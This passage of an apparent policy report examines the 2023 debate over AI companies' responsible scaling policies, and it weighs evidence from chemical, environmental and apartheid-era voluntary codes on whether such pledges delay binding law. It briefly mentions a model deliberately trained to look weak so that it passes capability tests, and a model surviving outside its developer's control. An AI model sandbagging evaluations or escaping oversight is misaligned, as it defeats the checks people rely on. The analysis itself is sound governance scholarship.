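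A commenter named Daniel replied to Leahy and Gabe that campaigning for a second-best policy is not dishonest. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage may campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and deceives nobody unless they hide their preference for $20 elsewhere. Similarly, a person could believe that an ideal society would pause and still think that RSPs made more sense to advocate in the actual one. Daniel also objected that most people do not use the word "lie" for keeping quiet about a belief. Another commenter, who worked in animal advocacy, thought that social movements would get nowhere if they refused to compromise or to meet people where they were. A third asked whether most staff at AI companies and at Open Philanthropy actually believed that all AGI progress should stop. If they did not, applying Leahy and Gabe's standard would mean accusing people of secret dishonesty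 when they really disagreed.

The charge of silence soon became much weaker. Leahy and Gabe had asked for a public statement that in a sane world all AGI progress would stop, and that if it did not, there was a greater than 10 percent chance that everyone would die. Christiano published his views on a pause the day their post appeared on the EA Forum, and Karnofsky followed on 27 October with a statement close to the one they had asked for.

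Daniel's comparison answers the moral charge but not fully the political one. A legislator who hears only $15 from economists who would prefer $20 will probably assume that no serious person wants more than $15. The compromise does no such harm if the legislator also hears about the $20. Christiano and Karnofsky stated their preference, but on forums that few legislators read. Neither METR's September page nor Amodei's Bletchley speech stated one.

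### Continuing until someone shows danger

Aguirre, whose institute had organized the open letter calling for a pause, commented under Hubinger's post that RSPs put the burden of proof in the wrong place. He said the letter was a response to companies racing to run ever larger training experiments without reasonable assurance that they were safe, rather than to any particular dangerous ability. He wanted companies to stop until somebody could show that the risk was gone, whereas under an RSP a company continues until a test indicates danger.

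He also objected to the assumption that any pause would be temporary. Researchers might find that nobody knew how to make the next generation of models safe, and he thought they might already have reached that point. The competitive pressure that drove a company to scale would also discourage it from pausing "until" it believes things are safe, and would push it to resume quickly if it did pause. Aguirre wanted outside bodies to decide whether a company could scale, after the company had shown them that it was safe.

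A commenter under Leahy and Gabe's post applied this worry to Anthropic, which had recently accepted the promise of $4 billion from Amazon. The commenter argued that a company in that position has a strong incentive to conclude that its latest model has not yet reached ASL-3, but did not claim that Anthropic had acted on that incentive.

Another commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* used the word "legitimise" most directly, writing that RSPs legitimized two assumptions. The first was that near-term scaling, before any tests are in place, carries only a trivial risk of human extinction. The second was that models will spend a long period capable enough to trip the tests but not to threaten human survival. If either assumption is wrong, a company could follow its policy and still cause a catastrophe. Hubinger answered that he would be very surprised if the next generation of models carried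 a substantial risk of extinction. The commenter shared his intuition but did not trust it, or anyone else's, enough to put the risk below 1 percent for each tenfold increase in training compute. The commenter calculated that a 1 percent risk meant 80 million expected deaths.

The two then found that they disagreed less than it had seemed. Hubinger thought the problem with a pause was that nobody had proposed a condition for ending it. The commenter granted that such a condition might end up looking much like an RSP, but wanted a moratorium until there were RSPs that countries around the world could accept. They differed mainly on what companies should do while other people wrote the rules.

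Habryka warned that once safety advocates endorsed a benchmark, a company that met it could claim the right to proceed, and billions of dollars would go into meeting it whether or not the model was safe. Greenblatt agreed that tests for when to move forward were very hard to design. He was more hopeful about tests that rule out a dangerous level of ability, but conceded that they might fail against a model deliberately trained to look weak.

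Wasil summarized RSPs as a promise to do nothing without proof of imminent danger. Karnofsky rejected that summary, though he accepted that RSPs differ from a call to pause now. Anthropic's policy partly supports each view. Its safety margin meant that the company did not intend to wait for proof, and its release test at ASL-3 shifted much of the burden of proof to the company. Below ASL-3, however, training continued by default. Amodei called this an advantage in the same October interview, saying that the plan "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary."

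### Spending political attention on a weak measure

Supporters of RSPs tended to compare them with having no policy at all. Wasil thought this was the wrong comparison, because some improvements leave the world worse off than it would otherwise have been. A weak measure may entrench the wrong way of thinking, or direct a short period of political interest toward something weaker than advocates could have won by asking for more.

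His example was the British government, which was about to host the Bletchley summit and, he believed, wanted something substantial to show the public. If companies gave it a mild solution that let ministers announce they had acted responsibly, the result could be worse than if the safety community had united behind a stronger demand. He thought the plan to promote RSPs had made more sense before 2023, when few people expected a British prime minister to hold a summit on extreme risks, a US senator to hold hearings on them, or the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to speak out publicly. By October the opportunity was larger, but in his view too many of the field's most talented people were still working on RSPs or at AI companies, and too few were campaigning.

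Simeon Campos, who had spent about ten months working on AI standards in European and international bodies, expected companies to push for a weak version of RSPs as the basis of law. They would argue that pausing was unrealistic, bad for innovation or dangerous in an international race. He thought officials would struggle to tell the weak version from a strong one because nobody had quantified the details that separated them. Officials would probably choose the weak version because it seemed to require no trade-off between safety and progress.

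Hubinger replied that passing RSPs into law early would make better rules easier to win later. He expected AI's growing economic importance to keep creating political opportunities, and he thought Campos could disagree only by assuming that dangerous AI would arrive before anyone got a second chance to legislate. Campos did say that time was short, so they really did disagree about timing. But Campos's argument could hold even with more time, if officials who had adopted the weak version felt they had dealt with the problem and stopped paying attention.

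A commenter on Karnofsky's post replied that asking for more had its own risks, because a campaign for an immediate pause would probably fail and might turn AI risk into a partisan issue, as had happened with climate change in the United States. The commenter thought that voluntary policies and public money for safety research were likely to succeed, and that the credit from those successes could support a pause when AGI was closer.

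Karnofsky's objection to fighting a partial improvement was moral, but there is also a practical one. If advocates had opposed RSPs and governments had then passed no law, companies would have continued without even a promise to stop. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano wrote that even Anthropic's preliminary policy created urgency around protective measures and made a pause more likely if the company could not put them in place quickly.

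Wasil treated political attention as scarce and easy to waste, whereas Hubinger expected it to keep returning. Neither offered evidence from other industries, where researchers have studied whether voluntary programs reduce the demand for laws.

### Praising an ideal policy while companies adopt a vague one

In October 2023 Anthropic's was the only real RSP, and it was considerably less demanding than METR's description of a good one. Habryka and Wasil both complained that supporters switched between the two. Supporters described a policy with clear tests and firm stopping conditions when explaining why RSPs mattered, but when critics pointed to gaps in Anthropic's document, they answered that it was a first version or that a voluntary measure could not be expected to do more. An official who heard the praise might think the actual policy had the strengths of the ideal one.

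Wasil set out what he thought a good policy would include:

- named tests for named dangerous abilities
- scores that would stop scaling, and lower scores that would allow it to resume
- safeguards chosen in advance, with reasons to expect them to work
- evidence that the tests would exist in time and would be cautious enough
- a way of dealing with competitors who adopted no policy or a diluted one

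He found little of this in Anthropic's policy, and he summarized its plan for ASL-4 as a request to trust the company to work it out later. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, he also wrote that the policy did not make clear under what conditions Anthropic would pause.

That last claim was too strong. Hubinger quoted the bolded commitment to pause whenever safety procedures fell behind, along with the ASL-3 security requirements and the score that would trigger them. Another commenter then objected more narrowly that the security requirements were a checklist Anthropic could complete whenever it chose. The commenter found it hard to imagine the company wanting to scale and being unable to, and so did not think this amounted to a commitment to pause. Hubinger conceded that it was relatively weak as a commitment to pause scaling, but maintained that missing security measures could still force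 a pause. The exchange ended with someone opening a prediction market on whether that would happen.

Under Hubinger's post, a commenter named Zach defended Anthropic on different grounds. He argued that writing the policy Wasil wanted was an unsolved research problem, and he doubted that anyone could write much better commitments. Wasil mostly agreed about the difficulty, but if nobody could yet write an adequate RSP, he wanted METR and Anthropic to tell governments so and to say that they would strongly prefer government intervention to buy time.

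Habryka suspected that vagueness was inherent in the RSP format. People treated RSPs as binding promises rather than forecasts that companies could freely revise, so companies had a reason to leave out their most important decisions, as Anthropic had done with ASL-4. He also worried that if the companies building AGI failed to fill these gaps within a few years, too many careers would depend on good relations with them for anyone to withdraw support effectively. By his account, most people working in AI safety already worked for those companies.

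Greenblatt, who had suggested withholding full endorsement for now, expected the Long-Term Benefit Trust, METR's staff and people inside Anthropic to make the company keep its commitments. He also proposed that employees write down in advance what would make them resign publicly. All three groups had some part in Anthropic's governance or in designing its policy, so his answer only partly addresses Habryka's concern about independence. In a later review of the dialogue, Greenblatt wrote that he wished he had said plainly that AI companies probably would not pause on their own. The hope for voluntary RSPs therefore had to rest on building consensus or motivating work on safeguards. A later comment on *RSPs are pauses done right* also criticized Hubinger for moving between RSPs as regulation and RSPs as voluntary commitments.

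### Campos's comparison with ISO 31000

Campos described in the most detail how the policies differed from what their name suggested. He compared METR's outline with ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general guidance on managing risk. Organizations that follow such guidance first decide how much risk is acceptable. They then look for everything that could go wrong, estimate how likely and how severe each outcome is, and reduce the risks until they fall below the limit. They monitor and report throughout.

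| Stage | ISO 31000 | METR's outline | Campos's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the limit | Define the amount and type of risk the organization will accept, and how it will measure likelihood and harm | *Limits*: abilities that would make scaling unsafe | Lists signs of risk but gives no acceptable probability of harm |
| Assessing risk | Study sources, scenarios, uncertainty and existing controls, and compare the result with the limit | *Protections* and *evaluation* | Has no systematic search for risks, and does not seem to cover dangers from abilities in combination |
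| Treating risk | Avoid, remove, reduce, share or knowingly accept the risk, and record why | *Response*: pause if protections lag behind | Without a limit, nobody can say when safeguards are sufficient |
| Checking and reporting | Monitor results and inform the people concerned | *Accountability* | Similar, but Anthropic planned to report after deployment, when people had already borne much of the risk |

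Campos's main complaint was the lack of a stated limit on risk. Anthropic had written that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own outside the company's control. Campos pointed out that "unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, and said he did not think Anthropic's staff could demonstrate the lower figure. METR's example threshold for biological weapons had the same weakness. It would apply when a model enabled most people with a life sciences degree to do about as well at developing a weapon as specialists with PhDs. Campos asked whether it would be acceptable for a model to give that ability to only 10 percent of them. He argued that nobody could answer without a stated limit on the risk.

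He contrasted this with nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires that a reactor design have a theoretical core damage frequency of at most once in 10,000 years, and the best operating plants reach about once in a million years. Campos agreed that engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands large AI models, but he thought that this made AI harder to call safe and did not excuse companies from estimating the risk. The nuclear industry also had little data when it began estimating the likelihood of rare accidents in the 1970s, and he believed that making those estimates had made it more cautious.

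Campos's own figures for AI were much rougher. He asked some forecasters and safety researchers he knew to estimate the annual chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, given how poorly testers could measure abilities at the time. Their answers were several times above 1 percent and ran as high as 5 percent. He did not say how many people he asked or give their reasoning, so the estimates are weak evidence. They do explain why he suggested "catastrophic scaling" as a more accurate name.

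He also attacked METR's escape clause, which he called the "white knight clause" because it allows a company to continue if it thinks less careful rivals would do worse. He argued that every company regards itself as one of the good ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would say they needed to be at the frontier to solve safety problems, and Meta and Mistral would say they were preventing a concentration of power. He was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weaker version.

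As remedies, Campos wanted companies to rename the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and to begin each with a statement that companies had adopted them unilaterally in a race, that nobody could show they were sufficient, and that governments should not implement them as public policy. He also wanted each policy to point to a separate document for regulators, setting out measures that its supporters did consider sufficient. Companies could promise to follow those measures if every other large developer accepted them under reliable enforcement. He proposed that an independent panel of forecasters and experts in risk management and AI publish its methods and estimate how likely it was that a state would steal an ASL-3 system, or that someone would use it to cause a catastrophe.

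METR's October revision met part of the first request by warning that voluntary commitments would be insufficient, and Karnofsky cited METR's edits in his reply to Campos. But the request to keep RSPs out of public policy conflicted with supporters' hope that RSPs would lead to law. Campos wanted governments to start from existing risk management and add METR's threat models, safety margins and technical tests.

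Hubinger found Campos's post frustrating because most of it argued that current RSPs were insufficient, which he already accepted. He thought they really disagreed about whether RSPs would make good regulation easier or harder to get, and that Campos had given this question only one short paragraph. This is a fair criticism of the ISO comparison, which shows that RSPs were incomplete but not that officials would treat them as complete. ISO 31000 is also voluntary guidance, and Campos reported that experts from other industries considered the ISO standards weak. A company could follow ISO 31000 and still regulate itself, perhaps with more credibility.

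Campos also doubted that companies would raise their ambitions quickly, and asked for an example of any industry that had done so within five years. Aviation had improved over decades, after repeated crashes. Karnofsky answered that industry-wide standards do often take years to revise, but that individual companies usually update their own policies faster. Neither discussed whether faster revision would make the policies stricter or looser.

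### The critique as a chain of premises

The five mechanisms support a single argument, although no critic sets it out in full. Its conclusion, that the advocates' backing did harm, requires all four of its premises. If each had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 24 percent. Rejecting the argument would not prove the supporters right, since their endorsement may have had little effect either way.

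1. **Advocates' support raised the policies' credibility.** People known for warning about catastrophe gave the policies a kind of approval that companies could not give themselves. The objections to the name and to praise for an ideal RSP describe how that approval could extend further than its authors intended. This premise fails if officials took their view of RSPs mainly from the companies or from their own advisers.

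2. **That credibility lowered the demand for law.** Officials might have decided to wait, or they might have legislated but asked for less. The second possibility matters because a government could pass a law that kept the companies' default of continuing until a test indicates danger, and Aguirre's objection would still stand. Christiano had predicted the opposite effect.

3. **Stronger law was otherwise available.** In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Geoffrey Miller cited surveys suggesting that a strictly enforced global pause would have considerable public support. Greenblatt replied that the public might support a pause on scaling but would probably not accept one that also stopped hardware production for a decade, which could effectively dismantle Nvidia and cost many jobs. The critics need not show that a global pause was possible. A licensing system or mandatory outside audits would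 be enough, provided that advocates could have won them by asking for more.

4. **The gains did not make up for the loss.** The possible gains include earlier testing for dangerous abilities, better security, staff with experience of applying the rules, and public commitments that outsiders could criticize. A supporter could accept the first three premises and still think these gains worth a somewhat weaker law. The comparison depends on how much stronger the lost law would have been, how long the delay lasted, and whether companies kept their promises in the meantime.

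## What does evidence from other industries say about voluntary rules and the demand for law?

The critics' second premise is that credible company policies lower the demand for law, an effect known as crowding out. In the 2023 forum debates, both sides argued about it mostly from intuition, although economists and political scientists had already studied it in other industries, mainly polluting ones. Their results support the critics on some points and the supporters of RSPs on others.

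### Regulating yourself to avoid a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, described how firms can head off a law by restraining themselves first. Demanding a law takes effort, because people have to learn about the problem, organize and lobby. The economists compared this to entering a market where an established company already operates. Established companies usually keep rivals out by making entry less rewarding, but an industry facing a possible law improves things for potential campaigners until a campaign is no longer worth the effort.

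Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose each ton of pollution that an industry cuts is worth $10 million to the public. A law would force a cut of 10 tons, and a campaign for it would cost the public $40 million and certainly succeed. If firms do nothing, the public campaigns, because it gains $100 million for $40 million. But if firms first cut 6 tons voluntarily, the law would add only 4 tons, worth $40 million, so the campaign would cost as much as it gained. The public is $60 million better off either way, but the firms avoid the cost of cutting the last 4 tons.

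That tie depends on the assumptions, and changing one of them at a time gives quite different results:

| Situation | Voluntary cut that prevents a campaign | Public gain from the voluntary cut | Public gain from a campaign if firms do nothing, after its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The campaign is sure to succeed | 6 tons | $60 million | $60 million |
| The campaign has an even chance of success | 2 tons | $20 million | $10 million on average |
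| Campaigners receive only half the benefits of the law | 2 tons | $20 million | $60 million |
| Firms promise 6 tons but deliver 2, and nobody checks | 6 tons promised | $20 million | $60 million |

The second row resembles the argument for RSPs. If a law may not pass, a small but certain improvement can be worth more than a major effort to pass it. Christiano and Karnofsky both thought the strongest measures were unlikely to pass, and they valued company policies partly for that reason.

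In the third row, campaigners give up too early because they ignore how the law would benefit everyone else. This may not fit AI advocates who fear human extinction. They presumably count the benefits to other people, so a small concession should not satisfy them. But it might satisfy a legislator who mainly needs to show voters that something has happened, which was Wasil's worry about British ministers before the Bletchley summit. The fourth row depends on whether outsiders can check the companies' promises.

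Maxwell and colleagues also found that firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation, as measured by membership in conservation groups, grew. This supports the first half of their account, that political pressure makes firms act, but it does not show that the firms' actions then reduced the pressure. If the account is right, praising companies early could backfire, because firms that no longer fear a law have less reason to improve on their first offer.

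Voluntary rules may also cause delay. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad built a model that includes activists, boycotts and a regulator, and found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. A delay of a few years might be tolerable for plastic packaging, but it would matter much more for AI if Campos was right that there was little time to legislate.

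### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

Researchers have tested crowding out more directly by telling people about a voluntary measure and asking whether they still want a law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) did this with three groups that demand environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, they asked people how much they supported strict regulations, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described steps that companies could take themselves and asked again.

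The steps varied in how demanding they were, for example using 70 percent or 30 percent recycled content in containers, and in whether all the companies in the industry took part or only half did.

Relatively modest measures reduced all three groups' support for stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when the whole industry joined. In simulations described in Malhotra's (2019) summary for general readers, supporters of regulation had the advantage in 68 percent of cases when companies did nothing, 16 percent when the whole industry adopted a weak measure, and 4 percent when it adopted a demanding one. The weak measure therefore had about four-fifths of the demanding one's effect. Malhotra concluded that industry-wide greenwashing (making a company look more responsible than it is) may work, and that outside audits may therefore matter more.

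Some of this drop in support is reasonable, because a ban achieves less if packaging already contains a lot of recycled plastic, as in the pollution example. It is more worrying that a weak measure reassured people almost as much as a strong one. The evidence has limits, however. Respondents answered the same question twice, just after reading about what companies might do, and some may have changed their answers because they thought they were expected to. Survey opinions are also easier to change than legislators' votes.

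In the experiments, wider participation made people want a law less, which is awkward for Hubinger's argument that once 80 percent of an industry accepted a standard, the obvious next step for a government was to bind the rest. Both could be true, because the experiments compared participation by half an industry with participation by all of it, and full participation leaves no holdouts to bind. But the experiments imply that the White House commitments, which 15 companies had signed by September 2023, were more likely to reduce demand for law than an RSP that only Anthropic had adopted. The commitments were also weaker than the RSP. METR hoped that more companies would adopt RSPs, which made sense as a way to reduce risk but could also have further reduced demand for law.

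In a survey experiment in Switzerland, hearing about corporate self-regulation lowered support for state intervention, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially. The experiment, reported in *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2020), used a nationally representative sample of 1,564 people, about 60 percent of whom initially supported intervention. Campaigners had proposed a constitutional amendment on how Swiss companies behave in other countries, which *Public demand for extraterritorial environmental and social public goods provision* (Rudolph, Kolcava and Bernauer, 2022) describes as an attempt to make a set of United Nations principles on business strict and binding.

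Of the experiments' findings, this one is the most relevant to the charge against safety advocates. A company's promise is more believable when people known for warning about its technology vouch for that promise, so their endorsement could further reduce demand for a law. Kolcava and colleagues did not test endorsements by outside critics, so this is an inference. A more favorable reading of their result is that people gave up on a law mainly when they had some reason to think voluntary rules would work.

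### When voluntary action raises support for a law

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found an effect in the opposite direction. They studied how news that companies had adopted a contested practice, such as selling cage-free eggs or using sustainable forestry, affected support for a law requiring it. People might conclude from the news that companies were already dealing with the problem, or that there was a problem worth regulating. In two studies, the news could increase support for the law, though the effect depended on people's political orientation.

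In their experiments, Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules stricter than what companies were already doing, while Dana and Nadler asked about rules requiring the same practice. Voluntary action could therefore make it easier to turn company practice into law and harder to pass stricter laws. If so, Hubinger could be right that RSPs would help governments pass laws modeled on them, and Aguirre could also be right that governments would then keep the approach he objected to, in which companies continue until a test shows danger.

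Dana and Nadler also describe two reasons why voluntary action might lead to tougher rules. Some firms adopt costly standards hoping that governments will impose them on competitors, and some regulators expect more from firms that present themselves as responsible. The first reason could apply to an AI company that has already paid for expensive safeguards. Such a company would have a commercial interest in a law that made its rivals pay too, but less interest in one that went further than its own policy.

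### Responsible Care after Bhopal

The experiments cannot show what companies do once a voluntary program has reassured people. The US chemical industry is a long-running case. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members produced most of the industry's output, responded in October 1989 with a program called Responsible Care.

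King and Lenox describe how the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities but not results. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing reductions in waste without saying how large they should be, so a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association had not expelled anyone for falling short, and a board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist."

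King and Lenox then compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic release reports that factories must file with the US Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated normal releases for a plant of each size and type, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that estimate.

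Members tended to be larger and better known than non-members, and dirtier for their size and line of business. In one analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with its own record over time, partly because that method estimates the program's effect only from firms that joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about concluding that the program had slowed its members' improvement, but more confident that it had not sped it up. They also acknowledged that members might have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully.

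Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly 50 percent over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have turned public attention toward the companies outside it. They call this protection a "smoke screen" because a shared label makes it harder for outsiders to tell careful companies from careless ones.

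The study measured pollution, not the demand for law, so it is not direct evidence of crowding out. It is relevant to the fourth row of the table, where a promise prevents a campaign and firms then do less than they promised. Comparing industries would not easily show whether voluntary codes reduce regulation either. Nash's study of trade associations' environmental codes found that they arise in industries that the public and government already consider unsafe or untrustworthy. Those industries would probably attract more laws anyway, so a simple comparison could make codes seem to encourage legislation even if they held it back.

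King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's own safety body, which the scholar Joseph Rees judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer companies to watch than Responsible Care, and regulation limited the competition between them. It could also turn to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice gave the commission its private assessment of a company, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need informed outsiders with the power to impose penalties. In 2023 no AI regulator had a comparable role in enforcing RSPs.

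Responsible Care did change. The association began moving toward outside verification. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox had directly helped the program achieve its promise. He thought effective programs depended on pressure from nongovernmental organizations or the threat of regulation, and often on independent checks.

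The chemical industry also had outside advisers, in a position similar to that of the safety advocates in 2023. *Environmental Ethics*, an essay by a former member of the association's Public Advisory Panel, describes seven years of examining the industry's claims. It concludes that self-regulation could benefit the public and might achieve part of what government regulation did, but that this was not nearly enough. The association abolished the panel in 2000 and ended its successor in 2006. Outside advisers can lend a program credibility for years without any power to make the industry live up to its claims or to prevent their own removal.

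### A voluntary code that became law

The Sullivan Principles were a voluntary code that did become law. They are also closer to RSPs than Responsible Care is in one respect, because they came from a critic of the companies' conduct. Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister and civil rights leader who sat on the board of General Motors, published them in 1977 for American companies operating in South Africa under apartheid. Companies that signed promised to desegregate their workplaces, pay equally for equal work and train Black employees for better jobs. Carnegie counts the code among the activist initiatives of the 1970s and 1980s and describes its record as mixed, though it helped show that people could pursue social reform by changing corporate behavior. Many opponents of apartheid thought the code gave companies a respectable reason to stay in South Africa.

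In 1986 Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over President Reagan's veto. The act required American employers with at least 25 workers in South Africa to follow a code of conduct much like Sullivan's. It also went beyond the voluntary code by banning new American investment there and many South African imports.

The case does not show that the code led to the law. Congress acted nine years later, after an uprising in South Africa and a large campaign for American institutions to sell their shares in companies that operated there. The campaigners kept asking for more than the code offered. Sullivan also limited his own support. In 1985 he gave South Africa two years to end apartheid, and when the deadline passed he called on American companies to leave. Greenblatt similarly proposes that Anthropic employees write down in advance what would make them resign publicly.

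### From environmental rules to AI

As of December 2026, no published survey experiment appears to have tested whether hearing about AI companies' voluntary commitments changes support for AI regulation. Related studies show that people generally prefer public rules, but they don't show how much company promises affect that preference.

The largest of these, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers seven countries. Its researchers asked people to choose between hypothetical regulatory schemes with varying features, to estimate how much each feature influenced their choices. On average, people preferred government authority to private authority, whether the AI was for workplaces, policing or warfare. The exceptions were Brazil, where respondents slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and India and South Africa, where they had no significant preference. Trust in technology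 firms was not significantly associated with support for regulation. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, the relationship between trust in the industry and support for regulation depended on whether the researchers accounted for how risky people thought AI was. Both findings are correlational, so neither shows what would happen if people came to trust a company more.

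American polls from June 2026 suggest that voters would be hard to reassure. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43 percent of adults said the rules AI companies proposed for their own industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and only 9 percent said they were mainly meant to protect the public. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86 percent of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Company promises may still have crowded out some support, since nobody knows how high it would have been without them. But if only credible initiatives reduce support substantially, as in Switzerland, this much suspicion should limit the effect of those promises on American voters.

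Suspicion of companies would protect voters less if the companies' critics endorsed the voluntary measure. But most voters in 2023 had probably never heard of an RSP, while everyone in these experiments' treatment groups had just read about a voluntary measure, so the results for activists and officials are more relevant to 2023 than those for the public. Specialists did sometimes draw the conclusion that critics feared. After the White House announcement, IAPP's *Spilling the tea on AI accountability*, a commentary for privacy professionals, said the commitments reaffirmed self-regulation as a viable solution.

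The other important difference is that companies in the environmental studies were acting for themselves, whereas Christiano, Karnofsky and METR praised RSPs and also said that they could not replace regulation. Such a warning might cancel the reassurance, or people might remember the praise and forget the warning. An experiment could test this with four groups. One would read nothing about company policies, one would read only about a company's RSP, and two would read that independent safety experts had endorsed the RSP, one with and one without a statement that the experts still wanted binding law. Comparing the last two groups would show whether the warning worked. To measure the effect that critics most feared, researchers would also have to ask separately about a law requiring companies to follow their own policies and a stricter law, such as one requiring a license before training.

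## Did governments and companies use the voluntary commitments as a reason not to legislate?

Some governments and companies did, though they rarely cited safety advocates. In 2023, three European governments proposed voluntary codes instead of binding rules for the most general AI models. Britain decided in 2024 that it would legislate only if it lost confidence in voluntary measures. In 2025, OpenAI offered voluntary agreements in return for relief from state laws, and in 2026 the Speaker of the US House of Representatives talked about an industry pledge when reporters asked about legislation. But governments also based binding duties on the companies' promises, and most opponents of AI laws gave other reasons, such as innovation and competition with China.

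Public statements are imperfect evidence of motive. A politician who already opposes a law may cite a voluntary pledge as a convenient justification, even though it did not influence their position. Another may lose interest in legislating after hearing that respected experts approve of company policies, and never say so in public.

### Washington's reporting duties

The Biden administration called the July 2023 commitments a first step toward binding obligations. President Biden took another step on 30 October 2023, when he signed the executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023). The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president authority over industry for national defense.

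The order required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and how the models had performed in red-team tests. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

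The companies' July promises had covered two of these subjects, red-teaming and the protection of weights. The administration presented the order as building on the work that had produced those promises, so in this case voluntary commitments came before a binding rule and officials cited them in its favor. The rule was modest, however, because a company had to report its test results but did not have to pass a test, meet a security standard or stop training.

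Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Its reporting duties ended too, because Congress had never passed an equivalent statute. In 2023, Karnofsky had worried that rules made by executive order could be undone this way. In the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), officials justified the decision by saying the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime." They objected to regulation itself and did not argue that the companies' promises had made it unnecessary.

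### Britain waits, then promises a law

The British government was the first to adopt the vocabulary of RSPs. On 27 October 2023, a month after METR's page appeared and days before the Bletchley summit, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*. The first of its nine recommended practices was "responsible capability scaling." Developers would set risk thresholds in advance, decide which safeguards each threshold required, and prepare to pause if the safeguards were not ready. The department did not require companies to adopt any of the practices.

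The day before, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had said in a speech that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate," because it believed in innovation and because it was hard to write sensible laws for something that nobody fully understood. He also said that governments should not rely on companies to "mark their own homework," and he announced a public institute to test models. He justified the institute by drawing on advocates who had warned that AI might cause human extinction.

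Wasil had feared that a mild solution from companies would let British ministers claim to have acted. Sunak's speech is weak evidence for that fear, because his reasons for delay would have applied even if no company had adopted an RSP. The government's February 2024 response to a consultation on AI regulation is stronger evidence. In it, the government wrote that it would consider legislating only if it was not sufficiently confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risks.

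This made the voluntary measures part of the official test for whether to legislate. Anyone who wanted a law now had to show that companies were breaking promises that no regulator was checking. The same paper acknowledged that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI, so ministers were using voluntary measures to justify delaying a law rather than to rule one out.

In May 2024 Britain and South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit, where sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without further safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. On paper this was much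 stronger than the White House commitments, which had no such condition, although each company set its own thresholds.

In the British government's announcement of the Seoul commitments, the prominent safety advocate Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt models that posed extreme risks. He was endorsing a government initiative and not Anthropic's or METR's RSP, but officials were still borrowing the credibility of someone known for warning about AI, as critics had described. The announcement also included his caveat that other regulatory measures would have to accompany the voluntary ones, so readers could see that he wanted law as well.

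British interest in legislation continued after the Seoul commitments. Labour won the general election in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the promise in the King's Speech that month. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the voluntary code was working and that a bill would make such agreements legally binding. He was using the success of voluntary measures as an argument for writing them into law, as Hubinger had predicted governments would.

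But the bill was delayed, and the Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were holding it back partly to align with the Trump administration. If so, the change of government in Washington delayed the British law more than confidence in company promises did.

### The three-country paper

France, Germany and Italy made the most direct attempt of 2023 to substitute voluntary rules for binding ones. In November, while negotiators were settling the final terms of the EU's AI Act, the three governments circulated a joint paper on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. They opposed what they called untested norms and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead.

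The three governments proposed that each developer publish a model card, a document describing what its model can do and where its limits are. A European body could help write guidelines and check the cards. There would be no penalties at first, though governments could create them later if developers repeatedly broke the code. The three governments argued that the danger lay in how people used AI, not in the technology itself, so the law should regulate applications.

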